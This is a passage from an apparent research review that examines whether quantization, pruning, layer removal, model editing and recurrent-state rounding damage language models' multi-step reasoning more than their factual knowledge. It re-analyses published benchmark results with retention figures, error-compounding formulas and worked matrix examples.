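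Developers may also have tuned their methods to preserve such scores. Von Rad and colleagues point out that researchers usually validate compression methods on MMLU and similar tests, and suggest that the field has unintentionally optimized for them. To test a related idea, they changed the calibration text, the sample that a pruning method uses to judge which weights matter, from general web text to mathematics and science problems. With SparseGPT, which removes weights and adjusts the rest to compensate, the change raised the pruned Llama's score from 36.9% to 55.0% on GSM8K, but also from 48.3% to 56.9% on MMLU. Retention rose from 48% to 72% on GSM8K and from 64% to 88% on MMLU, measured above chance, so the gap stayed at 16 points. In Qwen, MATH-500 rose from 43.2% to 59.0% while MMLU hardly changed, which fits the suggestion better. The new calibration text did not consistently benefit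 quantized models.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Correcting for blind guesses does not make a multiple-choice test equivalent to a test of recall. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question will score 50%, or 33% after correction, even if it could never name the right answer unaided. A small perturbation can leave a model with this kind of partial knowledge. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* found that when 4-bit Llama got a fact wrong, the right answer was usually still among its top five candidates. If none of the candidates ranked above it are among the options, the model will still get a multiple-choice question right.

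Some damage that looks like a loss of reasoning may also be damage to writing an answer at all, as the different ways of scoring MMLU used by Song and colleagues suggested. *UNICOMP* reports an experiment that also points to this. Von Rad and colleagues removed 9.6% of Llama's weights by pruning only the attention weights, only the feed-forward weights, or only one half of the layers. The pruned models kept 93–97% of their original knowledge score but only 10–21% of their reasoning score, and the researchers conclude that this pattern does not depend on where the pruning takes place. If the reasoning score averages the same three tests as in their main results, these figures are too low for a loss of reasoning alone. A model that failed every mathematics problem and guessed on GPQA would keep 75% of its GPQA score, and so would average 25% across the three tests. The worst pruned model averaged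 9.8%, so it must have answered fewer than one GPQA question in ten correctly, and it probably failed to give a valid answer to most of them. Its instruction-following score also fell, to 35% of the original.

Tests that require written answers can show much larger losses of knowledge. As part of their checks on truthfulness, von Rad and colleagues gave the models 100 questions from each of two question-answering sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD2. The original Llama answered 40% and 31% of them correctly, and Minitron-Depth 15% and 13%. Minitron-Depth therefore retained 38% and 42% of the original's accuracy, which is close to the 39% it retained on GSM8K and far below the 99% it retained on MMLU. The comparison is imperfect, since HotpotQA questions require combining facts and some SQuAD2 questions have no answer. The samples are small, but the drops are several times larger than would be expected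 from chance.

### Compressed reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues conclude, contrary to von Rad and colleagues, that removing weights harms knowledge more than reasoning. Their comparison has the advantage that guessing scores almost nothing on either test. They tested knowledge with 100 questions from MuSiQue, which have answers a few words long, and gave the models no documents to consult (a closed-book test). They tested mathematics with the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The table gives their results for the 70-billion-weight model, averaged over three runs.

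| Compression | AIME | MuSiQue, exact match | AIME retention | MuSiQue retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 13.3% | | |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 66.7% | 10.3% | 102% | 77% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 46.7% | 4.7% | 71% | 35% |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 23.3% | 6.7% | 36% | 50% |

Quantization to 3 bits lowered the knowledge score (MuSiQue) much more than the mathematics score. Removing half the weights with SparseGPT lowered the mathematics score more. These results fit poorly with the idea that knowledge depends mainly on the number of weights, because quantization removes no weights but lowered the MuSiQue score more than pruning did.

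The main evidence for that idea is a series of single runs with increasing amounts of pruning. When SparseGPT removed 40% of the weights, the MuSiQue score dropped from 13% to 6%, while AIME only fell from 63.3% to 56.7%. At 50%, MuSiQue was still at 6% but AIME had fallen to 26.7%, and at 60% both were zero. So the ability that seemed to fail first changed between 40% and 50% pruning. The early drop on MuSiQue was also only seven questions.

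MuSiQue is itself a multi-step test, since each question links several facts. If a question needs three facts and the model keeps 71% of its ability to recall each one, the product formula gives a retention of about 36% on the whole question. The 3-bit model retained 35% on MuSiQue and 71% on AIME. Its larger loss on MuSiQue could therefore come from chaining the facts, even if no single fact is especially fragile. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) provides some support for this. Quantization usually reduced factual recall only slightly, by an average of 0.77% in Qwen2.5-7B. When models had to link two facts without writing any steps, performance fell by as much as 30% on the first link and by an average of about 4% on the second.

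The models in the study by Zhang and colleagues also reasoned before they answered. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning lets models retrieve stored facts that they otherwise miss, even when a question doesn't need to be broken into steps. Damage to the chain of thought can therefore lower a closed-book score while the facts remain in the weights. Supplying documents helps distinguish damaged reasoning from lost knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues gave an uncompressed 7-billion-weight model ten retrieved passages per question, its score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 3.6 to 13.5, so missing knowledge had been part of the problem. The same check on the quantized and pruned 70-billion-weight models would show how much of their drop in score came from lost knowledge.

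Zhang and colleagues also searched for the weights that matter most to reasoning. For behaviours such as backtracking, they calculated a direction in the activations and then used gradients to estimate how strongly each weight matrix affects the behaviour. In the 8-billion-weight model, the highest-ranked matrix was the up-projection in the last layer, one of three matrices in that layer's feed-forward network. Rounding only this matrix, which holds 0.7% of all the weights, to 3 bits lowered average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 65.2% to 48.9%. In a model with all its weights quantized to 3 bits, restoring the last layer's feed-forward matrices to 16 bits raised the average from 46.0% to 52.6%.

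The last layer feeds directly into the choice of every token, so this apparent evidence for a fragile reasoning component may have another explanation. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model with the rounded up-projection wrote far more gibberish than one with a rounded matrix in the first layer. A fault that garbles text will lower scores on any test with long written answers. The 8-billion-weight model already scored as low as it could on MuSiQue, so the experiment cannot show whether the same matrix matters as much for knowledge.

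### Free recall on the knowledge side

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) had already found that pruning damages recall of knowledge first when the test formats match. The researchers pruned models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT, scored all the question-answering tests by exact match, and looked for the largest share of weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% in relative terms. The limit was 30% on closed-book TriviaQA, 50% when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and 70% on questions where the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, so that it had to rely on the passage. Models could also lose 60% of their weights and still infer a simple numerical rule from examples in the prompt.

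These results contradict any general claim that perturbations damage a model's knowledge less than its other abilities. They are weaker evidence about multi-step reasoning, because finding an answer in a passage takes few steps and no long written solution. Jin and colleagues compared recall with the use of information in the prompt, and a model could still use that information after losing the ability to carry out a long calculation.

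Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) found a similar order under quantization. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, they rounded the activations of four small models to 4 bits, after a rotation that spreads extreme values across many coordinates. At the best settings, the models lost 10–17% of their accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA and 11–23% on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches. They lost less than 4% on CoQA, where a short passage contains the answer, but answers on CoQA can earn partial credit, unlike those on the closed-book tests.

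Most of this was degradation, not just divergence. Across the two closed-book tests, each model lost 139–164 questions that it had answered correctly and gained only 44–58. The lost facts were mostly obscure. After quantization, each model lost 43–51% of the questions that only it had answered correctly. Of the questions that all four models had answered correctly, three models lost 6–9% and the smallest lost 19%. A test of widely known facts will therefore underestimate how much knowledge a perturbation removes, and exam questions drawn from textbooks may well be such a test.

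Sathyanarayanan and Xu also quantized the weights of these models to 4 bits with GPTQ, which allows a rough comparison with *UNICOMP*. In Llama-3.2-3B with activations already at 4 bits, quantizing the weights lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 50.3% to 42.9%, or 85% of the earlier score. In *UNICOMP*, the instruction-tuned version of this model kept 96% of its above-chance MMLU score, 93% of its GSM8K score and 90% of its MATH-500 score after 4-bit GPTQ. Free recall thus appears to have declined at least as much as mathematics. This comparison is suggestive at best, because rounding the activations first may have made the model more sensitive to changes in its weights.

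Results from Zhou and colleagues are evidence against this explanation. They tested 293 quantized models, measuring knowledge by free recall, including on TriviaQA, and reasoning with five tests, of which only GSM8K requires a written solution. This reverses the usual difference in format, yet reasoning was still the most sensitive to the number of bits. For each group of tests, they fitted a formula in which $-\ln k$ varies as a power of $\log_2 B$, where $k$ is the corrected score and $B$ is the number of bits. In a simplified version for all tests together, the power was −1.07, so going from 4 bits to 3 raises $-\ln k$ by about 28%. A corrected score of 60% would fall to 52%, and one of 90% to 87%. Reasoning's greater sensitivity in this formula therefore doesn't by itself imply a larger loss of accuracy, which depends on the starting score too. The reasoning group also includes ARC-Challenge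 and OpenBookQA, science tests on which a model can often succeed through recall.

### What holds when the formats match

The claim is partly right, in that the same perturbation to the same model can lower accuracy more on written mathematics than on free recall of single facts. Both the layer removals by Nepal and colleagues and the curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues lowered accuracy on GSM8K much more than on TriviaQA. Guessing cannot explain either result. Mathematics answers are longer than trivia answers, but that length is part of what makes a task multi-step.

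The evidence does not support extending this from mathematics to reasoning in general. Performance on logic puzzles held up after the curvature edit. In the pruning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the 70-billion-weight model solved no AIME problems after losing 60% of its weights, but it kept 94% of its above-chance score on Temporal Sequences and about 70% on FOLIO, a test of logical deduction. Those two tests are easier than AIME and offer a choice of answers, so difficulty or format could explain the difference.

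Knowledge has also not been shown to generally outlast reasoning. The results suggesting that it does rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, while free recall, especially of obscure facts, can fail as early as mathematics or earlier. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 4-bit weights does lower its MATH-500 score, but its flat MMLU score is weak evidence that its knowledge is intact. A fair test would use questions about single facts and single calculations, all requiring short written answers, with the two sets chosen so that the original model is equally accurate on both.

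## Does damage grow with the number of steps or with difficulty?

If small errors multiply along a chain, a perturbation should do more damage to a long problem than to a short one with equally hard steps. The other explanations don't require length to have this effect. Hard problems may contain more tokens where the model's top candidates are nearly tied, they may rely more on a fragile skill, or the original model's score on them may have more room to fall. Comparing school arithmetic with competition mathematics can't show which explanation is right, because competition problems are both longer and harder.

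Length and difficulty usually go together. Harder problems tend to need more intermediate results, each less obvious. Reasoning models also tend to try more approaches and check their work more on harder problems, which makes their answers longer. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote more tokens on problems rated higher on MATH-500's five-level difficulty scale. Sorting problems by answer length therefore also sorts them by difficulty.

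### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

One way to separate the effect of step count from that of difficulty is to repeat the same kind of step more times. A researcher could give the original and perturbed models running sums of 10, 20 and 40 additions. If each addition keeps 98% of its accuracy, the perturbed model will retain 82%, 67% and 45% of the original model's accuracy. If the damage instead occurs once per problem, for example because the model misreads the question, the percentage retained will be the same at every length.

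Another way is to match problems by how often the original model solves them. A longer problem with the same success rate must have easier steps, so the result depends on how the perturbation acts. Let the original model make an error at each of $n$ steps with a small probability $e$, so that its success rate is $S \approx \exp(-ne)$. If the perturbation adds a fixed risk $\delta$ to every step, the new success rate is

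$$S' \approx S\,\exp(-n\delta),$$

and retention depends only on the number of steps. If it multiplies every existing risk by a factor $c$, then

$$S' \approx S^{c},$$

and retention depends only on the original success rate.

If the original model solves a 5-step problem and a 50-step problem 80% of the time each, an added risk of 0.5% per step gives a retention of about 98% on the short problem and 78% on the long one. Multiplying each step's existing risk by 1.5 instead gives 89% on both. So even if errors compound exactly as the product formula assumes, a perturbation that multiplies existing risks will do the same damage to long and short problems of equal overall difficulty.

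### Larger losses on harder tests

Liu and colleagues provide the most cited evidence that quantization lowers scores more on harder tests. In April 2025 they tested seven reasoning models. Six were Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, and the seventh was QwQ-32B. They quantized the weights alone, the key-value cache alone, or the weights, activations and cache together. With the best method for each model, quantizing all three to 8 bits lowered the average score over five tests by less than one point. With 4-bit weights, the change ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 2.6, and with 3-bit weights, the loss ranged from 1.7 to 13.4 points.

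The 32-billion-weight Qwen model lost more accuracy on harder benchmarks when its weights, activations and cache were all reduced to 4 bits using FlatQuant, a method that learns to even out extreme values before rounding. Accuracy fell by 4.17 points on AIME-120 (four years of AIME problems), by 1.40 on MATH-500 and not at all on GSM8K.

These drops are equivalent to 5, 7 and 0 questions. On the log-odds scale, the drop on MATH-500, where wrong answers rose from 18 to 25, becomes larger than the drop on AIME (−0.34 against −0.17). Neither drop is distinguishable from chance. The models sampled their answers, Liu and colleagues mention no averaging over runs, and every AIME score is a multiple of 1/120, which is consistent with a single run. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points on AIME and 1.3 on MATH-500. (The true standard errors are somewhat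 smaller, because both models answered the same questions.) The 7-billion-weight model's AIME scores show how noisy single runs are: 45.0% before quantization, and 40.0% and 50.8% under two 8-bit methods.

A harsher perturbation in the same study, conversion to MXFP4, makes a better case. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format in which each group of 32 numbers shares a scale. The table gives the accuracy of the four largest models before and after conversion, with the change in log-odds in brackets.

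| Model | AIME-120 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | 55.8 → 25.8 (−1.29) | 94.6 → 88.4 (−0.83) | 93.9 → 91.4 (−0.36) |
| Qwen, 32B | 61.7 → 35.8 (−1.06) | 96.4 → 93.2 (−0.67) | 94.4 → 93.3 (−0.18) |
| QwQ, 32B | 73.3 → 32.5 (−1.74) | 96.0 → 91.2 (−0.84) | 96.3 → 95.2 (−0.28) |
| Llama, 70B | 59.2 → 6.7 (−3.01) | 96.0 → 66.4 (−2.50) | 94.1 → 89.5 (−0.62) |

The tests rank in the same order in every model and on both scales. The gap between AIME and GSM8K is well beyond sampling error in all four models, while the gap between AIME and MATH-500 is clear only in QwQ. Liu and colleagues also report larger losses on harder problems within MATH-500, but their example is a loss of just over 2% at the top difficulty level in the 14-billion-weight model, or about three problems.

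A large perturbation therefore does more damage on harder tests. To check whether longer answers fully explain this, we also need the answer lengths. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* reports both the damage and the answer lengths for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model with 3-bit GPTQ weights.

| | AIME | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer length, tokens | 12,700 | 3,900 | 1,900 |
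| Original accuracy | 45.6% | 93.2% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy with 3-bit weights | 30.0% | 91.0% | 90.1% |

If quantization added the same risk of error to every token, the losses on MATH-500 and GSM8K would each imply an AIME score of about 42%. The actual score was 30%, so quantization seems to do more damage per token on AIME than on easier mathematics. If quantization instead multiplied each token's existing risk, the MATH-500 loss would imply a score of 35%, which is closer. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests 90 attempts per model. With that many attempts, the 12-point shortfall from the first prediction is slightly less than twice its standard error, which is modest evidence that length alone doesn't explain the loss on AIME.

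### Sorting problems by their number of steps

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Trap*, grouped GSM8K problems by number of solution steps and compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a model. The 4-bit version scored 4.0 points lower on problems with one or two steps and 5.0 points lower on those with three or four, relative losses of 6.9% and 11.6%. On problems with five or more steps, accuracy was already too low to fall much further. They conclude that the loss depends on reasoning depth rather than general difficulty.

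However, their comparison does not hold difficulty fixed. The two relative losses imply that the original model solved about 58% of the shortest problems and 43% of the next group. If quantization multiplied the risk of failure by the same factor in both groups, a 4.0-point drop in the first would imply a 4.5-point drop in the second. The observed drop was 5.0 points, and sampling error could easily account for the difference. The larger relative loss may come from the extra steps or from anything else that makes the longer problems harder.

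*Through a Compressed Lens*, a study of factual recall from May 2025, comes closer to a controlled comparison because it tests each step separately. The models complete sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which requires identifying Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother's name, without writing anything in between. They also complete a separate sentence for each fact. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between accuracy on the two-step sentences and accuracy on the first fact.

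This correlation probably reflects differences between models as well as the effects of quantization, because ranking the accuracies of all 17 model versions in the study gives almost the same figure, 0.92. Llama3-8B also answered 4.45% of the linked questions at full precision but 20.94% after 8-bit quantization, which suggests a fault in the test of the full-precision model. Without Llama, and using retention instead of raw accuracy, the correlation is still about 0.82 across ten quantized versions of two Qwen models, so losing the first fact does seem to be associated with failing the linked question.

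With the separate scores, one can also test the product formula, which predicts that retention on the linked question equals retention on one fact multiplied by retention on the other.

| Retention | First fact | Second fact | Product | Linked question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit GPTQ | 89% | 96% | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 88% | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | 91% | 112% | 102% | 94% |
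| Qwen2.5-14B, AWQ | 70% | 88% | 62% | 88% |

The formula predicts one of the four results well. It is off by 8 to 26 percentage points in the other three, and in two of those three, accuracy on the linked question fell less than predicted. The loss on the linked question was never clearly larger than the loss on the first fact alone. The formula also fails for the original models. Qwen2.5-7B recalled the first fact 25% of the time and the second 39%, which would give about 10% if the two were independent, but it answered 21% of the linked questions. Well-known singers probably have well-known mothers, so a model that knows one fact is likely to know the other. These results show no sign of compounding, though two steps are too few to show much of it.

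### Long answers that survive

Some perturbations leave very long chains of reasoning almost intact, which is hard to reconcile with an appreciable added risk of error at every token. Liu and colleagues used two methods to store the key-value cache in 4 bits and tested Qwen models on AIME, where answers ran to more than 10,000 tokens. The 14-billion-weight model lost no accuracy with either method. The 32-billion-weight model lost none with one method and answered two fewer of 120 questions correctly with the other. A loss of two questions would mean an added risk of roughly three in a million per token. Sampling error allows for a risk several times higher, but even then most of the 10,000 tokens must be harmless.

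Reducing the cache to 3 bits did lower the same models' accuracy on AIME, by 2.5 to 10 points depending on the method. So length seems to matter only once each disturbance is large enough to affect the reasoning.

Another result separates the effect of long answers from that of hard questions. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers from Llama-2-70B. They chose the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, since removing it should disturb the later layers least, and then briefly retrained the model. MMLU accuracy hardly changed until they had removed more than 40% of the layers.

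The researchers considered whether the deeper layers might still matter because they carry out complicated computations, or because a model needs them whenever it writes many tokens before answering. To test the second idea, they had the model write a chain of thought for each MMLU question. Accuracy again stayed roughly level as they removed layers. But it fell immediately on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage without writing a chain of thought.

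Writing many tokens was therefore not enough to expose the damage, and a test without written steps could reveal it. But MMLU with a chain of thought is a weak test of long reasoning. The original model scored only about 43% with a chain of thought, compared with 69% when it answered directly (24% and 59% after correction for guessing). The chain lowered accuracy even in the undamaged model, so there was less ability left to lose. Many of the questions also need only recall, and an error in the written chain need not change the answer. Gromov and colleagues call their result initial evidence. The later experiments on removing layers support the same reading, since they found large losses in arithmetic at the first answer token.

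Broader comparisons support the same conclusion. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, grouped tests into common sense, knowledge and reasoning and corrected the scores for guessing. With 3-bit GPTQ weights, seven models retained on average 93% of their scores on common sense, 79% on knowledge and 78% on reasoning. If the number of steps determined the damage, reasoning should have fallen well below knowledge, unless few of the reasoning tests need long chains. Zhou and colleagues also traced how rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer, which affects even one-word answers. They found that some layers amplified the errors while others damped them, with less amplification in larger models.

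### Errors that build up from token to token

Liu and colleagues do suggest, based on one result, that quantization error builds up along the sequence. They controlled how long the models reasoned by cutting some chains short and extending others with the word "Wait". Longer reasoning raised accuracy on MATH-500, but by less in quantized models than in the originals. A simpler reading is that a model with weaker skills makes poorer use of extra time. The product formula alone does not predict this result either, because more steps can only lower the chance of success in that formula. Extra reasoning helps because much of it consists of checks and new attempts, not additional steps that must all succeed.

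The clearest case of accumulation comes from models with a different kind of memory. In many of their layers, some recent models use linear attention, which replaces the growing key-value cache with a matrix of fixed size, called the recurrent state. The model updates this matrix at every token:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t,$$

where $B_t$ adds new information and $A_t$ determines how much of the old state remains. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, studied what happens when the software rounds the state after each update. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the new rounding error, the total error $E_t$ obeys

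$$E_t = A_t E_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The matrix $A_t$ cannot enlarge an old error, but it may shrink it very slowly. Suppose for simplicity that each update keeps a fraction $a$ of the old error and adds a random rounding error of fixed size. The total error then settles at $1/\sqrt{1-a^2}$ times a single rounding error, which is 2.3 times for $a = 0.9$ and 22 times for $a = 0.999$. An ordinary cache avoids this build-up because it rounds each entry only once.

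Yao and colleagues measured the build-up on fixed text, which rules out token flips as a cause. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026, on 6,144 tokens of ordinary web text with its state rounded to 6 bits. Over the first 256 tokens, the average log-probability of the actual next token was 0.10 lower than in the original model. Over the last 256, it was 2.10 lower, which means the rounded model typically gave the actual next token about an eighth of the probability that the original gave it. In Kimi-Linear-48B, which controls its memory more finely, the gap grew only from 0.02 to 0.14.

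The effect on long answers was severe. The table lists seven tests for Qwen3.8-27B, ordered by the original model's average answer length. EvalPlus and LiveCodeBench are programming tests, IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions, and HMMT is a mathematics competition.

| Test | Tokens per answer | Original | 6-bit state | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 620 | 84.9% | 69.0% | 81% |
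| MATH-500 | 1,670 | 97.6% | 87.4% | 90% |
| IFBench | 4,710 | 53.7% | 26.3% | 49% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5,100 | 80.8% | 51.5% | 64% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5,640 | 85.3% | 30.4% | 36% |
| AIME 2026 | 9,730 | 87.7% | 34.0% | 39% |
| HMMT | 18,150 | 74.2% | 16.7% | 22% |

On MMLU, which the model also answered in writing but briefly, accuracy fell only from 82.3% to 78.9%.

The two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and EvalPlus, come close to the matched comparison described earlier. The original model scored almost equally well on both, but its LiveCodeBench answers were nine times as long, and retention was 36% on LiveCodeBench compared with 81% on EvalPlus. Difficulty, as measured by the original score, cannot explain that difference. The match is imperfect because tests with equal average scores can contain different mixtures of easy and hard problems, and these two require different kinds of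 program. Still, this is the strongest evidence so far that length itself can increase the damage.

A result from Yao and colleagues also supports the view that errors accumulate over steps. They kept the average at 6 bits but gave more bits to the parts of the state that have large rounding errors and retain information for many steps. This raised the AIME score from 34.0% to 60.4%. Their full method, which also fits the rounding scales more carefully and keeps a few parts in 16 bits, brought the score back to 87.2%.

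The build-up in these models depends on the number of tokens, not their content, so a long answer with few logical steps should also degrade. The build-up is also weak evidence about weight quantization in an ordinary transformer, where 4-bit quantization often leaves reasoning chains of similar length intact. Tests of agents do not yet show whether damage in ordinary models grows with the number of steps or with difficulty. For example, Lu and colleagues reported an average across long documents and long interactions, which combines the effect of a long prompt with the effect of many turns.

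### When later steps shrink an error

The same reasoning applies to the steps of a calculation. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, derive a bound on how far an early error can affect the final result. In the simplest case, each step depends only on the one before it, and an error grows by at most a factor $g$ from one step to the next. If every step also introduces an error of size $\varepsilon$, the error after $T$ steps is at most

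$$\varepsilon\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{T-1}).$$

The accumulated error never exceeds $5\varepsilon$ when $g = 0.8$, however long the chain, but it reaches about $187\varepsilon$ after 20 steps when $g = 1.2$. The full version adds up the effects along every path by which an early step can influence a later one.

Li and colleagues tested both situations in models they had trained for particular tasks. Qwen-1.5B learned to carry out standard graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths, on graphs with ten nodes. Its loss was higher when it worked from its own earlier steps than when it worked from correct ones, and this gap grew as the number of steps rose from one to six. These models were unperturbed. The bound overestimated the gap by a factor of about 8 for Qwen-1.5B and at least 100,000 for small Llama and Gemma models.

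The other task was to estimate the coefficients of a function by gradient descent, a method that improves a guess a little at a time. A small transformer became more accurate with more steps, even when the researchers added random noise. Each step moves the estimate toward the same answer from any nearby starting point, so it removes part of the error left by earlier steps. Later steps don't correct a wrong distance in a shortest-path calculation this way, nor do they correct a wrong sum in a word problem unless the model goes back and checks it.

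## Does the pattern hold for model editing and unlearning?

Model editing and unlearning target specific knowledge, so any loss of mathematical ability is a side effect. This loss counts as amplification only if it is larger on multi-step problems than on short questions equally unrelated to the targeted knowledge. A model that can no longer write sentences doesn't meet this condition, nor does one that fails only on the subject engineers wanted to remove.

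### How an edit writes a fact into the weights

The best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, change the second matrix of a feed-forward network. They treat this matrix, $W$, as a memory that takes in one vector, the key $k$, and returns another, the value $v = Wk$. (These keys and values are separate from those in attention.) One of the test edits that Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* links the company Irish Ferries to Rome. Writing such a fact takes four steps:

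1. The software chooses a layer. ROME uses causal tracing, which estimates how much each layer contributes to recalling a fact.
2. It computes a key for the company. It runs the model on several short texts that end in "Irish Ferries" and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the last token of the name.
3. It searches for a value that makes the model continue with "Rome" when this vector replaces the output of $W$ at that token. A penalty based on KL divergence discourages changes to the model's predictions on other prompts.
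4. It changes $W$ so that the new key returns something close to the new value, while the keys of existing knowledge return nearly the same values as before.

Suppose the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values, and those of $K_0$ and $V_0$ are the existing ones, which the software estimates from ordinary text. Step 4 then looks for the change $\Delta W$ that minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta W)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta W)K_0 - V_0\|^2,$$

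and the solution is

$$\Delta W = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer. MEMIT can write many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

A two-dimensional example shows where side effects come from. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let the existing keys be (1, 0) and (0, 1). An edit now asks for the value (5, 0) on the key (1, 0). The formula settles halfway between the old value and the new one:

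$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), but any key that has a component along (1, 0) now returns something different. For example, (0.6, 0.8) returns (1.8, 0.8). A model uses the same matrix for every token it writes, so an edit about a ferry company can disturb a step in an algebra problem if their keys overlap.

### Why repeated edits do more damage

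A matrix stretches some vectors more than others. Its condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

and in the example the edit raised it from 1 to 3. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, followed it through long series of edits to Llama-2-7B. Under ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, the largest stretch kept growing while the smallest hardly changed, so the condition number rose rapidly. Ma and colleagues attribute this to edits that overlap and add up. In their extreme case, $N$ identical changes to the matrix amount to one change $N$ times as large.

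They also derive an upper bound on how far an existing key would have to move after an edit to retrieve its old value. The bound loosens as $\kappa$ grows, so the 201st edit could do much more harm than the first, even if both edits are small compared with the matrix. The actual damage may be smaller than the bound allows.

The entries of the edited matrix also grow. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, measured the L1 norm, which reflects the absolute size of a matrix's entries. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, a series of ROME edits raised the norm by 317% and a series of MEMIT edits by 61%. Ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. A matrix whose norm has quadrupled is no longer slightly perturbed, so the later stages of such experiments reveal little about small perturbations.

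Norm and condition number cannot be the whole explanation. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), proposes multiplying the matrix by a rotation instead of adding to it, which leaves both numbers unchanged. A random rotation would also leave them unchanged, but it would scramble every value in the memory. The method works only because it uses a rotation chosen to keep existing outputs close to their old values.

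The direction of a weight change matters at least as much as its size. Liu and colleagues took an existing editing method, AlphaEdit, and halved the part of its weight changes that lies along the main directions of the original matrix. After 15,000 edits with this correction, Llama-3-8B kept its original performance on GSM8K, a test of multi-step arithmetic, and on three tests of language understanding and question answering. With the older methods, scores on all four tests approached zero.

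### Which abilities fail first

The most detailed figures on the order in which tasks fail come from older models. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited one fact after another in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options. The models had to write their answers on all four tests, which removes one of the usual differences between MMLU and GSM8K.

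The table shows retention at the points where damage first became visible or was still incomplete. Figures in brackets are corrected for guessing. BIG-Bench Hard has no corrected figures because it has no single guessing rate. PMET is a variant of MEMIT, and KN changes individual neurons it links to a fact.

| Model and edits | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
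| Llama, 20 by ROME | 96% (92%) | 95% (93%) | 95% | 103% |
| Llama, 50 by ROME | 59% (10%) | 34% (1%) | 71% | 29% |
| Llama, 100 by MEMIT | 97% (92%) | 91% (86%) | 94% | 68% |
| Mistral, 50 by ROME | 62% (37%) | 60% (44%) | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral, 100 by MEMIT | 39% (−1%) | 46% (24%) | 14% | 4% |
| Mistral, 10 by PMET | 100% (99%) | 55% (36%) | 98% | 102% |
| Mistral, 10 by KN | 100% (100%) | 94% (92%) | 99% | 87% |

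Test scores do not decline in the same order in all of these results. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama had clearly lost more on GSM8K than on the other tests. Its GSM8K score fell from 14.4% to 9.9%, a drop of about 3.6 standard errors. The order is the same in log-odds, which changed by −0.43 on GSM8K, −0.28 on CommonsenseQA and −0.11 on MMLU. The product formula could account for the gap here. Llama kept 92% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU. If it also kept 92% of its accuracy on each step of a four-step problem, it would keep 72% of its accuracy on the whole problem, close to the measured 68%. KN also lowered Mistral's GSM8K score before its MMLU score.

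Under ROME, scores fell in a different order. After 20 edits, Llama had lost a little on the other three tests and nothing on GSM8K. After 50 edits, GSM8K had the lowest raw retention in both models, but correcting for guessing reverses the order in Llama and puts the three corrected scores roughly level in Mistral. The correction may go too far, because a badly damaged model often fails to give any valid answer and so doesn't benefit from guessing. Llama, for example, scored 0.1% on MMLU after 100 ROME edits, far below chance. Under PMET, CommonsenseQA fell first.

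Li and colleagues conclude that editing harms different abilities to roughly the same extent. This fairly summarizes the averages but leaves out the MEMIT result. Their study also does not prove that reasoning fails first.

One apparent case of extreme amplification in their results is probably an error. A single ROME edit seems to lower the GSM8K score of Llama-2-7B-chat from 20.3% to 15.3% without lowering its MMLU score. But the scores listed for the edited chat model almost match those of the edited base model at every number of edits, and the base model started at only 14.4%. The most likely explanation is that the table compares the unedited chat model with edited versions of the base model.

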